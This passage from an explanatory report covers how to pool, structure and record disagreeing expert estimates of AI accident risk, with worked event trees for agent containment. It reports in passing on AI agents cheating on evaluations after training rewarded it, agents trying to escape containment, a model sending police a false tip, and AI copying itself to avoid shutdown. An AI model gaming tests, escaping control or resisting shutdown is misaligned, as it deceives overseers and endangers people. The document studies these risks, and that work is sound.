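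Neither official has made an error. Both already put the probability at 1%, so averaging their estimates changes nothing. Averaging their limits gives 1.2%, which would let the test go ahead and overrule the colleague, although it would look like a compromise. Someone with the authority to decide has to choose between the two views and explain the choice, preferably after hearing from the people who might be harmed.

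Pooled estimates become misleading when people adjust the probability they report to get the decision they want. If the cautious official claimed a 5% chance of harm to get the test cancelled, an analyst who averaged that figure with his colleague's 1% would report 3%, which nobody believes. Analysts who pool estimates should therefore ask people how likely they think the harm is and, separately, at what probability they would act.

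### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

A sceptic could reply that these disagreements are mostly about money and power. OpenAI faces lawsuits and a European investigation, so it benefits if people believe the breach was an outlier. METR also has conflicting interests. It has a reason to be mild because it needs developers to keep giving it access, but its work seems more important if people think AI is dangerous.

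The terms of access make the suspicion reasonable. When METR evaluated Sol, OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review. METR reports that OpenAI's review didn't change any of METR's conclusions and that Anthropic redacted nothing. It wants future agreements to limit companies to redactions. Some companies also don't use the checks available to them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the company's August report but did not.

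Commenters on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that nobody should call the Hugging Face investigation independent, because OpenAI had so much control over it. Their objection is a strong reason not to be reassured by what the investigators didn't find, but it casts less doubt on what they did find, since much of that embarrassed OpenAI.

Readers can check whether a statement helps the party making it, even though they can't see that party's motives. OpenAI's admission that its training had rewarded cheating is fairly credible because it reflects badly on the company. Its claim that its customer safeguards would have flagged most of the dangerous actions needs more checking because it reassures customers. OpenAI also asked the outside investigators to consider whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. That explanation is convenient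 for OpenAI because it shifts some of the blame to the test's designers, but the figures on unsolved tasks support it.

It also helps to know whether someone chose a rule before seeing the result. METR already counted cheating as failure before it tested Sol, so it can't have adopted the rule to make this model look weak. METR also said in advance that less visible misbehaviour could make it more concerned. A developer that was reassured whether or not misbehaviour was visible would not be learning anything from the evidence.

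Motives matter most when only the interested party can check the evidence. Anyone can use OpenAI's published figures to recalculate how often unsolved tasks came up on the message board. But the hundredfold improvement under customer settings comes from OpenAI's own preliminary experiments, so an outside team should repeat them before a regulator relies on the result.

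## Can divergent judgements be combined without losing the reasons?

Suppose a developer plans a series of agent tests and asks two teams how likely the series is to cause a severe accident. Both teams have read the same incident reports and answer honestly. One team says 0.1% and the other says 1%. (These numbers are invented.) Averaging the two answers wouldn't show the developer why the teams disagree.

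### Two kinds of average

The ordinary average is 0.55%. Statisticians call this linear opinion pooling, and an analyst who trusts one team more can give it a larger weight, w:

pooled probability = w × p₁ + (1 − w) × p₂

Logarithmic pooling uses odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

pooled odds = odds₁^w × odds₂^(1 − w)

With equal weights, this is the geometric mean of the two teams' odds, and it gives a probability of about 0.32%.

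The choice of formula matters most when somebody is very sure. If the optimists said one in a billion instead of 0.1%, the linear average would fall to 0.50%, while the logarithmic one would fall to about 0.0003%. A single extreme optimist therefore has little effect on the linear average but can outweigh everyone else in the logarithmic one. Real estimates can be this far apart. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 11 people sceptical of AI risk for the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the first answers ranged from one in a billion to 3%.

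Each formula has a technical advantage. With linear pooling, the pooled probabilities of separate kinds of accident add up to the pooled probability of any accident. With logarithmic pooling, teams that agree on how strongly new evidence points towards an accident get the same answer whether they account for it before or after pooling. But both formulas discard everything except the teams' probabilities, including the reasons behind them.

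### Where the teams differ

The developer can learn more by asking each team to split its estimate into steps, as in an event tree. Each team estimates the probability of each step given that the earlier steps have happened. A third team serves as a comparison.

| Team | An agent tries to get out | Containment fails | Severe harm follows | Severe accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
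| Pessimists | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Third team | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1% |

The optimists and pessimists differ only on containment, so they don't need to argue about what agents would try to do or how much damage one could cause. The third team reaches the same total as the optimists for quite different reasons, since it expects few escape attempts but has little confidence in the containment. If the developer had asked only for totals, these two teams would have seemed to agree.

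Averaging each step separately would be a mistake. For the optimists and the third team, it would give 0.11 × 0.275 × 0.1, or about 0.30%, three times what either team believes. An analyst who wants an average should average the totals and use the steps to explain the result.

The two teams may still disagree after hearing each other's estimates, because they started with different beliefs. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's proof that rational people must arrive at the same probabilities if they start with identical beliefs and all know one another's final probabilities. But it also calls the assumption of identical starting beliefs problematic.

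Each team can express its starting belief about containment as a beta distribution, a curve for probabilities between 0 and 1. A Beta(a, b) distribution has a mean of a ÷ (a + b) and carries as much weight as having already seen a failures in a + b trials. The optimists have Beta(1, 19), as if they had seen 1 failure in 20 trials. The pessimists have Beta(5, 5), as if they had seen 5 in 10. The developer then runs 20 comparable trials, in which agents try to get out, and containment fails in 3. Each team's new estimate is:

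probability that containment fails = (a + 3) ÷ (a + b + 20)

This gives 4 ÷ 40 for the optimists and 8 ÷ 30 for the pessimists.

| Shared evidence | Containment fails: optimists | Containment fails: pessimists | Severe accident: optimists and pessimists | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10% and 1.00% | 10-fold |
| 3 failures in 20 trials | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.20% and 0.53% | 2.7-fold |
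| 30 failures in 200 trials | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.28% and 0.33% | 1.2-fold |

Containment failed more often than the optimists expected and less often than the pessimists expected, so both teams had been wrong and neither had to give in to the other. But shared evidence can also move totals apart. If the third team also started with Beta(5, 5), its total would fall to about 0.05% while the optimists' rose to 0.20%, and the two teams that had seemed to agree would differ nearly fourfold.

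The calculation also depends on everyone accepting that the trials were comparable. If all 20 used copies of one model, with outcomes correlated at 0.1, they would provide only about as much evidence as seven independent trials. The gap would still be nearly fivefold. The pessimists might also object that staff knew the trials were coming. The teams should settle such questions before the trials, because afterwards each will be tempted to find fault with a result it dislikes.

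### Structured ways of asking experts

Most disputes involve more people than this and less convenient evidence, and several fields have established procedures for them.

| Procedure | How it combines opinions | What it preserves | What it tends to discard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooke's classical method | Gives more weight to experts who did well on test questions | Evidence of who is accurate | Reasons, and the views of experts with low scores |
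| Delphi | Repeats an anonymous survey, showing experts one another's answers | Reasons, if the organisers publish them | Minority views, if the organisers report only averages |
| IDEA | Averages private estimates made after a discussion | Each expert's range before and after | Reasons, unless someone writes them down |
| SSHAC | Builds a tree of rival explanations with weights | The range of defensible views and why they differ | Views that its evaluators consider indefensible |

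ISPOR, a professional society for health economics, covers Cooke's method, IDEA and a modified form of Delphi in its guidance on using expert judgement in healthcare (ISPOR, 2024). The guidance compares protocols partly by how they combine opinions and how much the experts interact.

In the risk analyst Roger Cooke's method, experts answer test questions from their own field whose answers the study team knows or will soon learn. For each question, they give a best estimate and a range. An expert gets more weight if the true answers fall inside the ranges about as often as they should, and if the ranges are narrow enough to be useful. The team then uses these weights in a linear pool. Experts with poor scores may get no weight.

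The containment trials can serve as one very small test. The optimists' starting belief gave a 6.6% chance of exactly 3 failures in 20, and the pessimists' gave 2.1%. By Bayes' rule, an analyst who had trusted both teams equally would now put about 76% of the weight on the optimists, and the weighted total would be 0.28%. Cooke's scoring formula is different and uses many questions, which is much safer because a team can easily be lucky once.

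Good test questions are harder to find for severe AI accidents. A team that predicts gateway failures well may still be bad at predicting how much harm an escaped agent would do. The two sides may also have similar track records. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, experts and skilled generalist forecasters were about equally accurate on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, and both groups underestimated AI progress.

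*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes that when nobody can score a question, forecasters should instead try to predict one another's judgements. If the optimists guessed that the pessimists put the probability of containment failure at 0.1, when the pessimists actually put it at 0.5, they would have failed to understand the other side. This seems useful as a test of understanding, but it is a weaker test of accuracy because people who all make the same mistake will predict one another very well.

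### What a panel average leaves out

In a Delphi study, experts give anonymous answers with reasons, read each other's answers, and then revise their own. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with someone senior. Repeated rounds of this can also remove disagreements that came only from misreading a question.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a large study of this kind, run in late 2025. Over three rounds, 272 experts judged 24 risks, estimating severity only for those in which they had expertise. They assigned probabilities to five levels of harm for the period to 2030. The top level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation.

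The experts' average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 AI risks if organisations took no further measures. The highest was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. That estimate fell to 12% if organisations made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Saeri and colleagues warn that the averages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, and that the catastrophes may be correlated, so combining the 18 figures as if they were independent would be a mistake.

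These averages hide several kinds of disagreement. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how uncertain the average is, not how much the experts differed. With enough experts, it could be that narrow even if half had said 1% and the rest 42%. The definition of catastrophe also combines very different events. If preventing a death is worth about $10 million, a million deaths are equivalent to $10 trillion, 100 times the financial threshold. One expert could have been thinking of a costly cyberattack and another of a pandemic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that experts may have imagined different policies when they read "pragmatic".

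The study does show where experts disagree about who is exposed to these risks. A rating counted as a consensus if 90% of experts were within one point of the median on a five-point scale. Of the cases with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81% met this test, but only 14% of those rated "moderately vulnerable" did. A median in the middle of the scale may therefore hide disagreement. The data are public, so other researchers can look beyond the medians. It would also be worth asking a similar panel to split its estimates into steps, as the two teams did.

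*A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, presents a method for work such as managing threatened species, where expert judgement is often necessary but prone to bias. IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best estimate, and a level of confidence in the range. The experts then compare answers and discuss them with a facilitator, mainly to clear up misunderstandings and test one another's reasoning. Each then makes a new private estimate, without having to agree with the group, and the facilitator averages these estimates. IDEA would suit the optimists and pessimists well, provided the facilitator recorded why each person changed their estimate or kept it.

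### Keeping rival explanations in the estimate

Engineers who design nuclear plants need to know how strongly the ground might shake in an earthquake much rarer than any on record. In the 1980s, two large studies of sites in the eastern United States gave very different answers. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) then wrote guidelines on the use of experts and concluded that many of the main pitfalls were procedural rather than technical. According to the NRC, many hazard studies used the guidelines over the following 15 years. *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018) sets out the current version.

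The SSHAC process aims to represent the "centre, body and range" of technically defensible interpretations. These are the most likely values, the general shape of the uncertainty, and the extremes that a well-informed person could still defend. In a thorough study, a small team of evaluators gathers the data and invites specialists to argue for their own models before sceptical colleagues. The evaluators then decide how much weight to give each model and write down why. A separate panel of reviewers watches throughout and can object if the team has ignored a serious alternative. The specialists don't vote, so a model gets no extra weight for being popular.

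The result is a logic tree, whose branches represent competing views of how the world works rather than possible events, as in an event tree. In the two-team example, before the trials, the tree would have two branches, with containment failure rates of 0.05 and 0.5. If each has a weight of one half, the mean is 0.55%, the same as the linear average. But the tree also shows that all the uncertainty comes from containment, so the developer knows what to test. The evaluators can change the weights as results come in. For instance, when researchers updated ground-motion models for central and eastern North America in 2013, they based the weights partly on how well the models matched recorded earthquakes.

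An analyst who carelessly combines different teams' estimates can create positions that nobody holds. Suppose the tree includes the third team's belief that agents rarely try to escape. Combining that with the optimists' confidence in containment gives 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.01%, which is a tenth of either team's estimate. This combination may be defensible, but the evaluators should decide that explicitly rather than accept the result by default.

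A full SSHAC study can take years, but a developer may replace its model within months. The guidelines allow simpler studies for simpler problems. For a series of agent tests, a reasonable study might need a one-page tree, an advocate for each view and an outside reviewer. The weights would also be less reliable than in seismology, which has many recorded earthquakes to check them against.

CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* goes further and argues that a single probability is often the wrong tool, because AI risk is dominated by ignorance, not randomness. In its example, one side of a die is known to have a star, and three others might. The probability of rolling a star is then at least 1/6 (its "belief") and at most 4/6 (its "plausibility"). Similarly, the developer could report a range from 0.1% to 1% without weights, which is better than inventing weights that nobody can defend. But a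 decision-maker can't tell from the range alone whether 1% is the view of most experts or of one outlier.

### An experiment with people who disagree

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, most of whom work at the Forecasting Research Institute, tested whether sustained discussion could narrow a much wider gap. The institute had found large disagreements about AI in its 2022 tournament. In April and May 2023, the team brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject.

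This was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated online, and each person had a video call every two weeks with a member of the other group, where the two tried to summarise each other's views.

The sceptics and the concerned group hardly converged. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little even to that fall, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the response of governments and the public to AI. Each group could list the other's best arguments much as the other group did, so misunderstanding wasn't the main reason they still disagreed.

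The groups also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Participants estimated how likely each event was and what they would think about catastrophe if it happened. The organisers worked out the figures for events not happening. The medians for five of the questions show how little the groups had in common:

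| Event by 2030 | Concerned: if it happens | Concerned: if not | Sceptics: if it happens | Sceptics: if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 6% | 32.4% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 28% | 16.7% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war | 40% | 18.9% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
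| US economic growth averages over 4% | 25% | 25% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The question about evaluators would be expected to narrow the gap between the groups the most, but only by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. One reason is that the median sceptic gave only a 1% chance that evaluators would find these abilities. If evaluators did find them, that sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold. The gap would still be about 24 percentage points, but the concerned group's estimate would be 25 times the sceptics' instead of around 250 times. Whether this is a large change depends on whether differences or ratios matter more to the reader.

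Both groups would respond strongly to their own peers, which is slightly worrying. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a change of mind among trusted people would signal surprising new information. Responding to peers for that reason is sensible as long as somebody in the group has looked at the evidence independently. If everyone is waiting for everyone else, the whole group could change its mind for no good reason, or fail to change it when it should.

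The groups disagreed partly about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave fairly similar probabilities (40% and 30%) to a broader set of bad outcomes within the next thousand years, which included very low human wellbeing. In their reasoning, the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments, while the concerned group drew on what has happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived.

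This is discouraging for anyone who hopes pooled incident reports will settle the question of human extinction. But the two teams' dispute about containment is much easier to resolve, because the developer can test containment this month. The sceptics were also more willing to learn from demonstrations of dangerous abilities than from theory, and incident reports can supply such demonstrations. The groups were small, and the organisers had chosen them for their disagreement, so ordinary regulators and engineers may find it easier to agree.

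Collaboration between people who disagree can be useful even if nobody changes their mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scientists who had taken part in such projects whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Some of these said they had learned under what conditions each side was right. That would be very useful to a developer, for example if containment held against one kind of agent and failed against another.

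In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 experts and forecasters about what would change their estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters judged how informative each would be. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular ones on forecasting websites. Still, the best question in the whole comparison was only about 6% as informative as a perfect prediction would be. The process was also laborious, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews that produce one or two questions each. A pool of incident reports could use this shorter format, asking each contributor what finding would most change its estimate.

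### Putting dissent on the record

Air accident investigators have long had a way to publish disagreements. Under international rules, the country leading an investigation sends its draft report to the other countries taking part. If one of them objects, the lead country must either revise the report to include the substance of the objection or, if the objecting country wishes, attach that country's comments. In the United States, members of the National Transportation Safety Board can also add their own statements to a report.

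The investigation of the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019 shows why it matters to keep the reasons behind divergent judgements. Ethiopian investigators and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) agreed that faulty sensor data had led the Boeing 737 Max's software to push the nose down. The Ethiopians blamed electrical faults for the bad data, while the NTSB thought that something, probably a bird, had hit the sensor. The NTSB also wanted the report to say more about the crew's actions. Ethiopia's final report linked to an outdated version of the NTSB's comments, so the NTSB published the current ones itself. Readers can see from the two documents that the dispute about the sensor affected the case for inspecting the wiring but not the case for fixing the software.

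A shared AI risk assessment could attach dissents to individual steps. After the 20 trials, the pessimists' entry might look like this:

| Entry | The pessimists' dissent |
|---|---|
| Step in dispute | Containment |
| Estimates | 0.27, against 0.10 in the main assessment |
| Kind of disagreement | Factual: how far the trials apply to newer models |
| Reason | A newer model may find weaknesses that the trials didn't cover |
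| What would change their minds | Fewer than 20 failures in 200 trials with the newest model |
| Effect on the total | 0.53% instead of 0.20% |
| Effect on the decision | None, if the developer adds a second gateway |
| Next review | Before the developer changes the model |

The developer can see from the third row whether more trials could help. *Why They Disagree*, a study of podcast debates about AI risk, provides simple labels for this row: it classifies each side's premises as definitional, factual, causal or moral.

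The dissenters should write the entry themselves, because a developer summarising its critics' views would be tempted to make them sound weaker. The developer should be able to remove only technical details that would help an attacker. The form should also allow someone to accept the total but reject the reasoning behind it, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of automated research.

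### Acting before everyone agrees

A regulator has to issue one decision, but she can often do so without settling on one probability. Suppose a severe accident would cost $1 billion, the tests are worth $4 million, and a second gateway would cost $800,000 and halve the chance that containment fails. After the trials, the optimists expect a loss of $2 million without the second gateway and would go ahead, while the pessimists expect a loss of $5.3 million and would cancel. With the gateway, the expected losses fall to $1 million and $2.7 million. Both teams would then buy the gateway and go ahead, although their estimates of the risk still differ by the same ratio.

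Sometimes no option suits everyone. If she then wants to minimise the expected loss, she would naturally use the linear average, because the expected loss rises in direct proportion to the probability. With equal weights, the average is 0.37% after the trials. She should still publish the two estimates behind it, because a reader who sees only 0.37% can't tell that it combines the views of two groups. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the forecasting researchers, describes the aim as making people's starting points visible: "Experts think this; accurate forecasters think this." He adds that both might be wrong.

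Recorded dissent can also become an excuse to do nothing. A company that doesn't want to pay for a second gateway could commission a dissenting report and then call for more research. The best protection is to decide in advance what happens while the dispute continues. For example, the tests could stay suspended until the trials are finished, or go ahead with the extra gateway by a fixed date. Dissenters should also have to state which decision their view would change. If it would change none, the dissent belongs in the record but is not a reason to wait. As another safeguard, the SSHAC process lets evaluators give an indefensible view no weight as long as they explain why.

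A more serious problem is that a tree can make a shared mistake look like agreement. Both teams put the chance of an attempt at 0.2. If the true figure were 0.8, both totals would be a quarter of what they should be, and the teams would not discover the error by discussing containment. The tree may also omit a path to harm. It assumes that an agent has to escape containment, but the model that sent the Philadelphia police a false tip was already on the open web. If paths like that added 0.3 percentage points to the risk, the totals after the trials would be 0.50% and 0.83%, and the missing paths would account for more than half of the optimists' total.

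The developer can reduce this danger by having outsiders build their own tree before they see the first one. An analyst can also check the first tree by trying to place each incident from the pooled reports on it. If 3 out of 10 don't fit, the tree accounts for only 70% of them, and a crude correction would divide both totals by 0.7. That correction assumes severe accidents follow much the same routes as the incidents people have noticed so far, which may be wrong. But both teams would at least learn that the tree they had been arguing over was incomplete.
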